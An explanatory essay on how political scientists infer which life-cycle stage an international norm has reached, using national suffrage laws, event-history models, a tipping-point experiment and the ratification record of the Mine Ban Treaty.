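# Measuring which life-cycle stage an international norm has reached

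## What the stages of a norm are and why they must be inferred

An international norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for actors of a given kind, usually states. Examples include the standards that governments should not torture prisoners, armies should not attack medics, and states should let women vote. Scholars of international relations often describe norms as passing through a life cycle. A few advocates promote the norm, many states then adopt it within a short time, and eventually hardly anyone questions it. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out this model in 1998, and much of the vocabulary for describing a norm's stage, such as "emerging" and "well established", still comes from it. Researchers cannot observe a stage directly, so they have to infer it from laws, treaties, speeches, conduct, excuses and surveys, and this evidence does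 not always point to the same stage.

The definition of a norm settles some of what counts as evidence for one. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, breaks this into three parts: an actor, an action that others expect of that actor, and a sense that the actor ought to perform it. A community has to share all three, and they have to be specific enough for someone to identify a violator. Drinking coffee in the morning is a habit among American adults rather than a norm, because it has an actor and an action but nobody shames those who abstain. The belief that elections need regulating has the "ought" but no actor. Jurkovich classes it as a moral principle, which becomes a norm once people expect governments to do the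 regulating.

"Appropriate" here means what the community concerned considers appropriate. Slaveholders and many of their neighbours thought slavery was appropriate, and Finnemore and Sikkink count beliefs about racial superiority and divine right among the powerful norms of the past. Saying that a norm has reached a late stage therefore doesn't imply approval of it.

### The three stages

The first stage, emergence, starts with norm entrepreneurs, Finnemore and Sikkink's term for advocates with strong ideas about how their community should behave. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then helped found the organisation that became the International Committee of the Red Cross. It promoted its cause through a treaty, the first Geneva Convention. Finnemore and Sikkink find the motives of such people hard to explain without empathy, altruism or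 commitment to an idea, though they add that many act in line with a new understanding of their own interests. Norm entrepreneurs work by persuasion, renaming and dramatising a practice until their audience sees something ordinary as wrong. Sometimes they give offence on purpose, as the suffragettes did when they broke windows and chained themselves to fences. They also have to displace older standards. Dunant's colleagues, for example, faced commanders who regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war. To do all this, norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and usually the support of some governments.

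Emergence ends at a tipping point, when a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this rarely happens before about one-third of all states have adopted it, but that it also matters which states do. A state is critical if the norm's purpose cannot be achieved without it, or if its moral standing sways others. In the campaign against anti-personnel land mines, a country that neither made nor used mines was not critical in the first sense. France and Britain both produced them, and when they decided in mid-1997 to support a ban, this may have contributed to the rush of support later that year. South Africa under Nelson Mandela was critical in the second sense. The norm spread even though the United States refused to join. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that scholars had no theory of why norms tip and no criteria for predicting where or when one would,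 and in practice researchers have mostly identified tipping points in retrospect.

The next stage, the cascade, is faster than emergence and also works differently. Before the tipping point, governments seldom adopt the norm unless a strong movement at home demands it. Afterwards they adopt it with little or no such pressure. For women's suffrage, this change came around 1930. The mechanism is now socialisation. States that already hold the norm praise those that follow and criticise those that do not, sometimes adding sanctions or rewards, while international organisations and advocacy networks press for new laws and monitor compliance. Governments give way partly for legitimacy, since citizens judge their rulers in part by what other countries think of them. They also want to show that they belong, and leaders want others to think well of them. A law that a government passes during the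 cascade to look like a modern state, despite indifference at home, is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than one that a movement spent decades winning.

Internalisation comes at the far end of the cascade, when actors take the norm for granted, conform almost automatically and stop debating it, as few people now debate whether slavery is useful. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute this partly to habit and partly to professional training, which gives lawyers, soldiers, doctors and economists standards that they carry into the agencies where they work. A norm may never get this far. Many of the campaigners against slavery and for women's votes also organised a powerful temperance campaign, but it never reached a tipping point.

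### Indirect evidence and the danger of a circle

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that evidence of a norm can only be indirect, as it is for most other motives in politics, such as interests or perceived threats. Norms are easier to study in one respect, because people who feel bound by a norm tend to explain their actions, and their explanations leave a record. When the United States kept land mines in South Korea, it explained why it felt compelled to do so. Finnemore and Sikkink take the explanation as a sign that the United States recognised the emerging norm against land mines, since without that norm it would have had nothing to justify.

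This record is thinnest at the stage where the model says a norm is most powerful, because actors who no longer consider whether to conform no longer talk about it. Finnemore and Sikkink give an example from their own profession. In its first fifty years, the journal *International Organization* published only one article on gender or women. They suggest that scholars had internalised a norm that the subject was unsuitable, so they did not think of submitting such work. That may be right, but the count of articles could be just as low if there were no norm and scholars simply had other interests. Distinguishing the two explanations requires further evidence, such as how colleagues reacted when somebody did submit an article on the subject.

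Finnemore and Sikkink add that researchers should measure a norm separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain, a rule on which all later measurement depends. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a norm against a certain weapon restrains states, and she measures the norm's strength as the share of states that do not use the weapon. If she then compares the norm's strength with states' behaviour, measured as the same share, she will find a perfect fit. This fit cannot show that the norm restrains states, because she has compared a number with itself. She would find it even if no government had heard of the norm. The norm would also score high if states avoided the weapon because it was useless, too expensive, or sure to provoke retaliation in kind.

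If each violation lowers N by definition, researchers also cannot ask how often governments break a norm they accept, which is among the most interesting things to know about a norm. Researchers can avoid this problem by estimating N from what actors say, sign and condemn, and keeping B for the comparison. Conduct is still evidence of whether the norm guides what states do, but that is a separate question. The temptation to merge the two questions persists. *Rethinking Norm Change* (2024) lists a focus on behavioural measures among the obstacles that still hamper the study of how norms develop.

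The 1998 model still partly has this problem because the definition of its third stage, internalisation, includes near-automatic conformity. A researcher who calls a norm internalised has therefore already described behaviour, and cannot then use internalisation to explain that behaviour.

### Stage, strength and robustness

A norm's stage is a category, while its strength is a matter of degree. Finnemore and Sikkink themselves accept that norms are continuous and command different levels of agreement. *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations* (2021) defines strength as the extent of collective expectations related to a principled idea, and criticizes scholars for constantly calling norms strong or weak with inconsistent terms and no agreed measures. On this definition, a norm can gain or lose much strength without changing stage. Assigning a norm to a stage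 also makes a claim about the process behind its support, which a strength score does not. Two norms might have equal support, one because movements in each country fought for it and the other because governments were copying their neighbours, and only the second would be cascading.

The strength of a norm is also ambiguous. Stimmer (2025), in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, distinguishes the norm that states invoke to justify themselves from what they conclude from it about how to act. States may agree on one but not the other, and Stimmer argues that this affects how strong the norm is and how stable any settlement will be.

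Robustness is a broader notion. Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Norms*, credit it to Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, who asked how far a norm is accepted in argument and how far it influences conduct, and who divided these two dimensions into four indicators. A norm can rank high on one dimension and low on the other, as when governments unanimously condemn a practice that many of them continue. A single combined figure would hide this difference. A norm that all states profess and half obey would get the same average as one that half profess and all obey. Yet the first has an enforcement problem, while the second may be closer to a common habit than a norm. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, find that assessments of robustness vary widely with the concepts behind them and have often led to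 competing conclusions.

### What to fix before measuring

Three choices come before any counting, and each can change the answer.

The first is the exact wording. Political scientists slip into treating "sovereignty" or "slavery" as a single norm, but Finnemore and Sikkink point out that each is or was a collection of norms and practices whose mix has varied over time. States may no longer dispute one component while still arguing about another.

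The next question is whom the norm binds. Jurkovich's test is whether a violator can be identified, since states can keep endorsing a standard that binds nobody in particular without ever breaking it. Her example is sustainable development. States have signed agreements to promote it and may well share the principle, but it remains unclear who should do what. Other scholars have wondered why this supposed norm does not change state behaviour as the life-cycle model predicts. On Jurkovich's account, the reason may be that it is not a norm, so the model does not apply to it.

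The last choice is which population of states to count. Norms can be regional, and a cascade may redefine what is proper for European or liberal states without affecting other states. If thirty states in a region of forty have adopted a norm, they make up three-quarters of the region but less than one-sixth of the 193 members of the United Nations. These two proportions suggest different stages.

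A study of "the health norm" could reach any of three results, depending on how it words the norm. Jurkovich accepts the case for a limited norm of universal access to essential medicines, in particular the antiretroviral drugs that treat HIV. People have come to expect specific behaviour of specific actors and can press those who fall short, and that kind of pressure belongs to a cascade or a later stage. The broader wording "everyone ought to have adequate health care" does not describe a norm, because there is no agreement on who owes the care: the national government, foreign states, charities or private foundations. It states a moral principle, which has not entered the life cycle. A third wording, that the national government must ensure access to health care, looks like a norm in emergence, because Jurkovich saw activists in the United States still trying to establish it in 2019.

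### Whether norms advance in a line

Many later scholars doubt that norms follow the 1998 model at all. Krook and True (2010), in *Rethinking the life cycles of international norms*, object that the model treats a norm's content as fixed while the number of adopters changes. They see norms as processes, and think norms often spread because they are vague enough to mean different things to different governments. Their evidence comes from two standards that 189 states endorsed at the United Nations women's conference in Beijing in 1995. One calls for including women among decision-makers, the other for considering how every public policy affects women and men. More than 100 countries have since introduced quotas for women candidates or set up government offices for women. Yet the two standards grew out of separate policy areas, converged briefly in the mid-1990s, and then developed separately,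 often in tension with each other. Someone who tallied support for "gender equality" after Beijing would have recorded one norm in full cascade and missed the divergence.

Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, make a related criticism. They say the model rests on a "stability assumption" that a norm's meaning stays fixed once international institutions have adopted it. They argue that norms are in principle open to dispute, and that some disagreements emerge only when someone tries to apply the norm. After Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in 2008, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, proposed that the UN Security Council invoke the responsibility to protect, a doctrine about protecting populations from mass atrocities, to deliver aid without the government's consent. The UN's own adviser on the doctrine called this a misapplication. France had been interpreting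 the norm more broadly than most other states, a difference that a list of the doctrine's supporters would not have revealed.

Such disputes need not mean that a norm is failing. *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff 2024) describes contestation as an essential and often normal part of any normative order, and distinguishes disputes over whether a norm covers a given case from disputes over whether it should bind anyone. *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argues that even outright rejection can help to stabilise a norm, because governments that reject one nearly always give reasons, and in doing so confirm that it exists and fix a meaning for it. This seems right about the norm's existence and meaning. It is less clearly right about the norm's strength, since a long run of states explaining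 why a rule should not bind them would not normally suggest that the rule is strong.

*Norm internalisation revisited* (García Iommi, 2019) keeps the life cycle but redefines its last stage. A norm is internalised when it has formal validity, social recognition and cultural validation at the same time among those it concerns. These terms come from Wiener's work. Roughly, they mean that the norm stands in official agreements, that groups in regular contact treat it as binding, and that individuals find it fits the expectations they bring from their own background. The definition no longer requires automatic compliance, and actors continue to argue after internalisation, mostly about how the norm applies. The article tests both versions on the prohibition of torture. A government that abuses detainees while insisting that its methods are not torture fails the 1998 test of near-automatic conformity.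 It may still pass the revised test, because it disputes what counts as torture without challenging the ban. Another advantage of the revision is that conduct is no longer part of the definition, so one can ask without circularity whether internalised norms restrain anybody. The drawback is that the three conditions, especially cultural validation, are harder to observe than behaviour.

García Iommi also adds a fourth stage, regression, for norms that become obsolete, change or give way to others. This largely answers the criticism that the model treats norm development as linear. Finnemore and Sikkink never claimed that every norm completes the cycle. A stage can summarise the evidence about one wording of a norm, among one set of states, at one date, without predicting what will happen next, and an assessment at a later date may differ.

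Scholars disagree about how often norms fall back. *How Norms Die*, an essay on torture and assassination in American security policy, holds that norms that once seemed well internalised do die and that their death needs explaining. Percy and Sandholtz (2022) reply in *Why norms rarely die* that claims of norm death are empirically wrong. The two sides may disagree partly because they are considering different groups of states. Lesch and colleagues found that the American challenge to the torture ban in the early 2000s did not spread to other states and left the wider human rights regime intact, so the norm could have been weakening in the United States while remaining strong almost everywhere else.

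## National laws and the one-third threshold

In the life-cycle model, states adopt a norm slowly until the tipping point and quickly afterwards. National laws are well suited to testing this because they have dates. A researcher picks a law that embodies the norm, records the year each state passed it, and checks whether adoptions sped up and whether the reasons for adopting changed. She needs both findings to identify a cascade, in which states respond to one another, because a war or an economic crisis can also push states separately to pass similar laws within a few years.

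National laws can also show that a norm is spreading before treaties do. When women's suffrage began to spread quickly, around 1930, international rules did not yet cover it. The first intergovernmental agency for women's issues, the Inter-American Commission of Women, was created only in 1928, and Finnemore and Sikkink note that suffrage spread in much the same way in regions without such a body.

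### Women's suffrage before and after 1930

*The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan 1997), the main study of this case, analysed when 133 countries gave women the vote between 1890 and 1990. Finnemore and Sikkink draw on it when they report that 20 states had adopted women's suffrage by 1930 and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

Finnemore and Sikkink count from 1848, when campaigners for women's rights met at Seneca Falls in New York State. Twenty countries adopted women's suffrage in the 82 years to 1930, or about 0.24 a year. Another 48 did so in the next twenty years, or 2.4 a year, which is ten times as fast. If the count starts in 1893, when New Zealand became the first country to let women vote in national elections, the earlier rate is about 0.54 a year and the later one is between four and five times as fast. That is still a large acceleration,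 but less than half the tenfold figure.

A second problem is that the number of states has grown. Finnemore and Sikkink describe 20 states as about one-third of the total in 1930, which implies about 60 states, 40 of which had not adopted. Yet 48 adopted over the next two decades, so some of them must not have counted as states in 1930. The total kept growing. The United Nations had 51 founding members in 1945 and has 193 members now, according to its *UN Member States on the Record*. Because more states can adopt, the yearly count can rise even if no state has become more likely to do so.

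Many of the newcomers also never made a separate decision about women's suffrage. Pew Research Center's *Key facts about women's suffrage around the world* (2020) reports that 80% of the African countries it covered introduced universal suffrage between 1950 and 1975, often together with a first constitution. Teele's *Women & the Vote* (2020) estimates that a colonial power or a conqueror imposed women's suffrage in 28% of countries. Sasaoka's *女性参政権成立の計量分析* ("a quantitative analysis of the introduction of women's suffrage", 2023) lists adoption dates by country. Eleven French colonies in Africa share the date 1956, so one decision in Paris appears as eleven adoptions. The same list dates suffrage in thirteen former Soviet republics to 1990, although women there had voted under Soviet rule. A researcher who counted these dates unchecked would find a false wave of adoptions at the end of the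 Cold War.

### Hazard rates and event-history models

The usual remedy is to replace the annual count of adoptions with a hazard rate, the chance that a state without the law adopts it in a given year. Suppose 40 states lack the law and two of them pass it in a year. The hazard rate is 5%. Later, newly independent states bring the number without the law to 80, and four of the 80 pass it in a year. The count has doubled, but the hazard rate is still 5%. Towards the end of a norm's spread, the count understates the pace of adoption. If only six states lack the law and three adopt it in a year, the hazard rate is 50%, but the norm can look as if it has stalled because the count is low.

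Event-history models relate the hazard to its possible causes. Each state contributes one observation for every year in which it could still adopt, and drops out of the data once it has. A simple version is:

log(h / (1 − h)) = a + b × D + c × S

Here h is the hazard for one state in one year. D is domestic pressure, which is 1 if the state had a national suffrage organisation the year before and 0 otherwise. S is the share of states that had adopted by the previous year. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of adopting, a form that keeps h between 0 and 1. The researcher estimates a, b and c from the data. If a tipping point occurred, b should be large before it and small afterwards, and the reverse should hold for c.

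In an invented example, a is −4 throughout. Before the tipping point, b is 1.5 and c is 0, so a state without a suffrage organisation has a 1.8% chance of adopting each year and a state with one has a 7.6% chance. After the tipping point, b is 0 and c is 4. The organisation now makes no difference, and every state's yearly chance rises from 6.5% when a third of states have adopted to 21% when two-thirds have.

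Ramirez and colleagues fitted a fuller model to two periods, 1890 to 1930 and 1931 to 1990. According to Sasaoka's summary of the results, a country was more likely to adopt women's suffrage in the early period if it was Western, had a national women's organisation, or was within five years of gaining independence, before or after. In the later period recent independence still mattered, as did the share of adopters in the country's region, the number of adopters in the world, and having an organisation that belonged to the international suffrage alliance. Being Western now lowered the chance, presumably because the Western countries still without women's suffrage were the reluctant ones, such as Switzerland, which did not adopt it until 1971.

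This is close to what the life-cycle model predicts, and it is better evidence for a cascade than the acceleration alone. It is weaker evidence that the change was sudden. If domestic pressure had lost a little influence each year for a century, fitting the model separately to the two periods would still give different results. Ramirez and colleagues describe a decline in national influences, and a growth in international ones, "throughout the twentieth century". To locate a break at 1930, one would have to compare that year with other possible break points, such as 1918 and 1945, and test whether b and c differ between the periods. Finding that a variable is statistically significant in one period and not in the other is not enough to show that its effect changed.

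Domestic pressure is also hard to measure. Teele notes that no good cross-national data exist on the size of suffrage movements over time. Teele does count Turkey among the few countries that acted without a massive local push, which fits the life-cycle model's account of late adopters. A local branch of the international alliance is both a domestic organisation and an international link, so its effect after 1930 is partly evidence that domestic campaigners still mattered.

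Sasaoka's own analysis supports the idea that states followed their neighbours, but raises doubts about the timing. It uses a model like the one above, with equal suffrage for women as the outcome. For 1900 to 1950, only the share of adopters in a country's region had a clear effect, while women's participation in civic organisations did not. A rise of ten percentage points in the regional share multiplied the odds of adoption by about 1.4, with a plausible range from almost no effect to 1.8. Because the period runs past 1930, this doesn't prove that imitation mattered before the supposed tipping point, but it doesn't show the reversal that the life-cycle model describes either.

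The regional share is a more informative predictor than the world total. The world total is the same for every country in a given year, so its effect is hard to separate from other worldwide changes. Regional shares differ within the same year, so they can be compared. But neighbours often share a war, a coloniser or an ideology. Paxton, Hughes and Green (2006), in *The International Women's Movement and Women's Political Representation, 1893–2003*, studied more than 150 countries, and by Sasaoka's account found that both the growth of international women's organisations and Marxist-Leninist government made suffrage more likely. A communist government that gave women the vote may have been following its own doctrine rather than the example of other states.

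Party interest is another possible motive. In the largest group of countries, 44% of Teele's total, some men had the vote before women did. Teele argues that politicians there supported reform when they faced strong competition and expected women to vote for them. In Québec, the Liberals resisted women's suffrage one year and accepted it in the next legislative session, with an election approaching. Researchers cannot tell from an adoption date whether a government believed women ought to vote or wanted their support at the polls.

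### Where the one-third figure comes from

Finnemore and Sikkink illustrate their one-third threshold with suffrage in 1930 and the land-mine ban, which about 60 states supported by May 1997. They call the threshold a tentative hypothesis, partly because states carry unequal weight, and it doesn't establish whether a norm that reaches a third of states will keep spreading. Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, agree with the political scientist Richard Price that no quantitative rule can fix how many states must follow a practice before it is a settled norm.

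The suffrage figure depends on how one counts. Teele finds that more than 30 countries had given women the vote on the same terms as men by 1930, which would be about half of 60 states. Pew Research Center counts at least 20 countries that gave women the vote before the United States did in 1920, so its dates put the twentieth adoption a decade earlier than Finnemore and Sikkink do. About half of those countries first did so under Russian or Soviet control, or shortly after leaving it. By contrast, Our World in Data's *Women have made major advances in politics* (2024) puts the share at only one country in six at the start of the Second World War. The definitions in Our World in Data's *Women's universal right to vote* explain much of the gap, because the dataset covers most colonies as well as independent countries and counts a country only if virtually all women may vote.

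Britain's adoption of women's suffrage can reasonably be dated to 1918, when women over 30 who met a property qualification got the vote, or to 1928, when women could vote on the same terms as men. The United States acted in 1920, but many Black women in the South could not vote until after 1965. The total number of countries also depends on the definition used. The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) gives one widely used rule: from 1920, a state must either belong to the League of Nations or the United Nations, or have at least half a million people and receive diplomatic missions from two major powers. The codebook still makes exceptions. For example, it excludes India between the wars because India did not control its own foreign policy, although it had a seat in the League. Researchers who apply the one-third threshold need to settle these definitions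 before looking at the adoption curve, because otherwise it is easy to pick the ones that put one-third where the acceleration begins.

Even if researchers agreed on the count, the threshold would not necessarily be a good predictor. Finnemore and Sikkink chose suffrage and the land-mine ban knowing that both had spread widely. A forecaster needs to know how many norms reached one-third and then stopped spreading, and a sample of successes excludes those norms.

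A norm can also appear to tip when it has no threshold. Suppose each remaining state's yearly chance of adopting (the hazard) is proportional to the share of states that have already adopted. The hazard then rises smoothly from the first adoption to the last, with no jump at one-third. But the share takes nearly three times as long to climb from 1% to one-third as from one-third to two-thirds. Someone looking back at this curve would see a long, slow start followed by a rush, and could easily mark a tipping point near one-third. A real threshold would require a jump in the hazard or a change in what drives it, and the event-history results for suffrage offer only suggestive evidence of both.

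### What an experiment on committed minorities adds

Researchers cannot vary the number of early adopters in historical cases, but Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) did so in an experiment, described in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*. They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name.

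In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the population, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new one at the end. Most members switched in the five groups where confederates made up between 25% and 31%. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate was enough to change the outcome. The result matched a model in which people choose the name that has worked best in their recent encounters, and in that model the threshold rises with the length of their memory. Earlier estimates of the critical minority had ranged from 10% to 40%, and Centola and colleagues stress that they do not expect 25% to be universal.

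This experimental 25% and Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third measure different things. The 25% is the share of people who never give way, while the one-third is the share of states that have adopted a norm, including many that were persuaded by others and some that could still reverse their position.

The experiment's setting also differs from international politics. Participants had no reason to care which name won, and gained only by matching their partner. A government that opposes women's suffrage objects to the policy itself, and can keep refusing with few consequences even after its neighbours have changed. Centola and colleagues also placed participants in a fully connected network, where anyone could meet anyone else at random. States deal mostly with neighbours, allies and trading partners, and some states have far more influence than others. Participants did not know how large their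 group was or how many had switched, whereas governments can follow the number of adopters, which campaigners publicise. The experiment shows that a sharp threshold can exist and that the size of the minority can cause the change, but it is not evidence that the percentage would be the same among states.

### From statute to enforcement

Adoption dates don't show whether a country applies the law. Ecuador gave literate women the vote in 1929, the first Latin American country to do so, but made voting compulsory only for men. It extended the duty to literate women in 1967 and dropped the literacy test in 1979. Sasaoka's list dates equal suffrage in North Korea to 1948, but elections there offer voters no choice of candidate, so the law required the government to give up almost nothing. Sociologists call this gap between formal rules and practice decoupling.

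The political scientists Andrew Cortell and James Davis study a norm's domestic salience, meaning the weight it carries in a country's own politics, by looking at public debate, national institutions and policy. According to Simmons and Jo, Cortell and Davis argued in 2005 that a state's domestic policy agenda is a "more objective and replicable measure" than its international actions. Two researchers can record the same figure from the same budget, but they may well disagree about whether a speech is sincere. Simmons and Jo treat domestic commitments as an indicator of internalisation.

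A criminal statute is stronger evidence that a government accepts a norm than a declaration of principle is, because a statute exposes people to punishment. But governments can also pass one for other reasons. The International Criminal Court, which tries genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, is meant to complement national courts. A government that wants to try such cases in its own courts therefore has a practical reason to make these acts crimes under its own law, whatever it thinks of them.

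An agency with its own staff goes further, because its employees acquire an interest in enforcing the law. Its budget is useful evidence because the legislature normally has to renew it each year, often under a new government. But a low budget may reflect poverty rather than indifference. Comparing it with the budgets of other agencies in the same country, and tracking the agency's share of spending over time, helps to distinguish the two.

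Prosecutions are the most direct sign that a law is in use, particularly when the defendants are the government's own officials. Their number means little without some idea of how many offences occurred. Five prosecutions suggest a working law if there were ten credible complaints, but a law that officials mostly ignore if there were a thousand. If there are no prosecutions, people may be obeying the law, or the state may not be enforcing it, as when torture is banned but no prosecutor investigates it.

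The laws that foreign audiences seldom notice are the most useful for telling a cascade from internalisation. Other governments and advocacy groups can easily see when a state passes a headline statute and can praise it, but they are less likely to follow the implementing regulations, the instructions to local officials or the funding for inspectors. If states are adopting mainly under international pressure, many should pass the statute and neglect these other measures, and late adopters should neglect them more often than states where a domestic movement won the law. Once officials take the norm for granted, the measures should follow without outside prompting.

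New constitutions provide another test, because their drafters have to decide again who can vote. Teele reports that every new constitution since 1950 that gave men the vote has given it to women on the same terms. This is good evidence that drafters no longer treated excluding women as a normal option, although colonial powers had already settled the matter in many of these countries. By the time Kuwait enfranchised women in 2005, almost every other state had already done so, and researchers could learn little more about the norm from adoption dates. They can still observe whether governments keep the law. Pew Research Center found that few countries had ever withdrawn women's right to vote, but women in Afghanistan, which adopted it soon after independence in 1919, lost and formally regained it several times.

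## Treaty signatures, ratifications and withdrawals

Treaty records are among the easiest evidence of a norm to collect, because a treaty gathers many governments' commitments to a single text and the depositary, often the United Nations, publishes the date of each one. But a state joins a treaty in several steps that can be years apart, so when a cascade seems to start depends on which step a researcher counts. This choice matters for the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Treaty, against anti-personnel land mines, which Finnemore and Sikkink used to illustrate their one-third threshold. States began to leave the treaty in 2025.

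### From negotiation to entry into force

Negotiators first agree on a treaty's text, which does not yet bind anyone. They finished the text of the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo on 18 September 1997. Governments then sign the treaty to announce that they intend to join. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets the general rules, a signatory need not yet carry out the treaty's duties, but it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime.

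A signatory agrees to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it. The state completes its domestic procedure, often a vote in parliament, and then deposits a document with the UN Secretary-General, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *States Parties*. States that missed the signing period can instead accede, a single step with the same legal effect. Landmine Monitor's *Status of the Convention* (2014) notes that the Mine Ban Treaty was open for signature only until it entered into force.

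A treaty enters into force on the date it starts to bind the states that have ratified it. The Mine Ban Treaty required 40 ratifications and then a wait of about six months, and each state that has joined since then has had a similar wait. Lebanon, for example, acceded on 1 May 2026, and the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon* gives 1 November as the date the treaty took effect there. A party may never use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. It must also destroy its stocks within four years and clear its mined land within ten.

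A signature is weaker evidence of commitment than a ratification. When Greece and Lithuania signed the Mine Ban Treaty, they declared that they would ratify it once the conditions for carrying it out were in place. Greece took almost six years to ratify and Lithuania more than four. By contrast, Austria, Mauritius, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland declared that they would apply the treaty provisionally, before it legally bound them. A researcher who records only ratification dates would miss that extra commitment.

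### Entry into force as a sign of critical mass

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest in a footnote that a treaty's entry into force "may be a useful proxy" for the critical mass a norm needs. They reason that treaties, by setting a minimum number of ratifications, implicitly recognise that a norm needs enough support before it counts. This proxy is attractive because the date is public and researchers cannot pick a threshold that suits them.

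Negotiators set the number of ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force, and that number varies widely. The convention against torture needed 20, the convention on cluster munitions 30 and the Chemical Weapons Convention 65. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. More than 170 states have ratified, but several of the 44 have not, and the treaty was still not in force a quarter of a century after it opened for signature. If entry into force were the proxy for critical mass, a norm with more than 170 formal supporters would lack it, while a norm with 20 would have it.

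According to the UN treaty record, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, the land mine treaty received its fortieth ratification on 16 September 1998 and so entered into force on 1 March 1999. It would have entered into force in December 1998 if negotiators had required 20 ratifications, and in August 1999 if they had required 65. The choice of threshold could thus have shifted the apparent tipping point by eight months without any state acting differently.

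Forty states were also only about a fifth of the world's total, well short of one-third. The gap happened to close during the six-month wait, and 67 states had ratified by the time the treaty entered into force. A threshold does give some information about critical states, since negotiators often choose it with particular governments in mind. The 44 states in the test-ban treaty all had nuclear reactors, so their participation mattered most. Entry into force is therefore a fair sign that the negotiators' own condition has been met, but a poor basis for comparing norms.

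### When the land-mine cascade began

Finnemore and Sikkink date the tipping point to May 1997, when about 60 states supported a landmine ban. They write that a cascade followed and "124 states ratified the Ottawa land mine treaty in December 1997". The UN record contradicts this. It lists 121 signatures in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December (the usual figure is 122, which CMAC's *Anti-Personnel Landmines* gives for the whole month) and only three ratifications, by Canada, Ireland and Mauritius. The treaty did not gain its 124th party until May 2002.

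The table counts states from the day they deposited their documents, and removes them on the day their withdrawal took effect.

| Period | Joined | Left | Parties at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1998 | 55 | 0 | 58 |
| 1999 | 32 | 0 | 90 |
| 2000–2003 | 51 | 0 | 141 |
| 2004–2007 | 15 | 0 | 156 |
| 2008–2017 | 8 | 0 | 164 |
| 2018–2024 | 0 | 0 | 164 |
| 2025 | 2 | 3 | 163 |
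| 2026, to early December | 1 | 2 | 162 |

The date of the one-third mark varies by up to twenty months depending on what researchers count. It falls in May 1997 if they count declared supporters, on 3 December 1997 if they count signatures, and on 27 January 1999, when the 64th ratification took place, if they count binding commitments. The shape of the curve also changes. Signatures jump all at once because governments signed together at a ceremony, whereas ratifications rise steeply for two years and then more slowly.

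Finnemore and Sikkink's case for a cascade still holds despite their mistake, because ninety states joined within about two years, which is fast. But the mistake weakens their claim that the rush came straight after the tipping point. States signed within months, but parliaments took years to turn those signatures into obligations. All 133 signatories eventually ratified, 124 of them by the end of 2003, although the Marshall Islands took until March 2025. Researchers could not have known in 1998 that this would happen, and some signatories of other treaties have never ratified them. The United States, for example, signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and has not ratified it.

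The signature is probably better for dating a change in political support, because ratification also depends on crowded legislative timetables. Ratification is a better measure of how far states have committed themselves. A study that compares several norms needs to use the same act for all of them.

### Cascades that campaigners engineered

The jump in December 1997 followed a deadline set fourteen months earlier. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states at a conference in October 1996 and ended it by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a finished ban. Talks on mines under the UN convention on conventional weapons required every state to agree and had yielded only modest limits. Supporters of the ban negotiated outside the UN's disarmament bodies, so opponents had no veto.

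*Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova 2019) examines this campaign and the one that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The United States, Russia and China opposed both treaties. Petrova argues that a norm can take off because great powers oppose it, whereas scholars usually say that new norms emerge either because great powers back them or despite their opposition. Campaigners and leading governments then engineer a cascade that starts earlier than the life-cycle model predicts and works differently. Governments join because they want to lead, and campaigners praise those that step forward. Imitating peers and shaming laggards matter less at this point.

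US opposition might help a treaty because a middle-sized country gains more distinction by championing a treaty the United States resists than by signing one it drafted. The cluster-munition campaign followed a similar timetable to the earlier one. Norway began the process in February 2007, 94 states signed the convention in Oslo in December 2008, and it entered into force in August 2010.

If Petrova is right, a steep rise in signatures is weak evidence that a norm has passed a tipping point in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. Their cascade depends on pressure to conform, which grows with the number of adopters, whereas the prestige of joining early shrinks as others join. Both mechanisms can produce the same rapid rise, and only evidence about why governments joined, such as cabinet papers or interviews with officials, can show which one was at work. The early count also over-represents sympathisers,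 because a process that bypasses opponents brings together the states most likely to sign.

### Why the count flattens

The number of parties to the Mine Ban Treaty hardly rose after 2007, although about 40 states were still outside it. The hazard rate, meaning the share of states that could join in a given year and did, also fell, so the slowdown was not simply due to having fewer states left to join. The rate was about 29% in 1998, about 2% a year from 2008 to 2017, and zero for the next seven years.

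The hazard rate can fall even if the norm is not weakening. If 150 willing states each have a 30% chance of joining in any year, and 40 others will never join, about 45 states join in the first year, or 24% of the total. By the eleventh year, only about four of the 44 states still outside are willing, and the rate has dropped to 3%. It drops because most of the willing states have already joined, not because any government has changed its mind.

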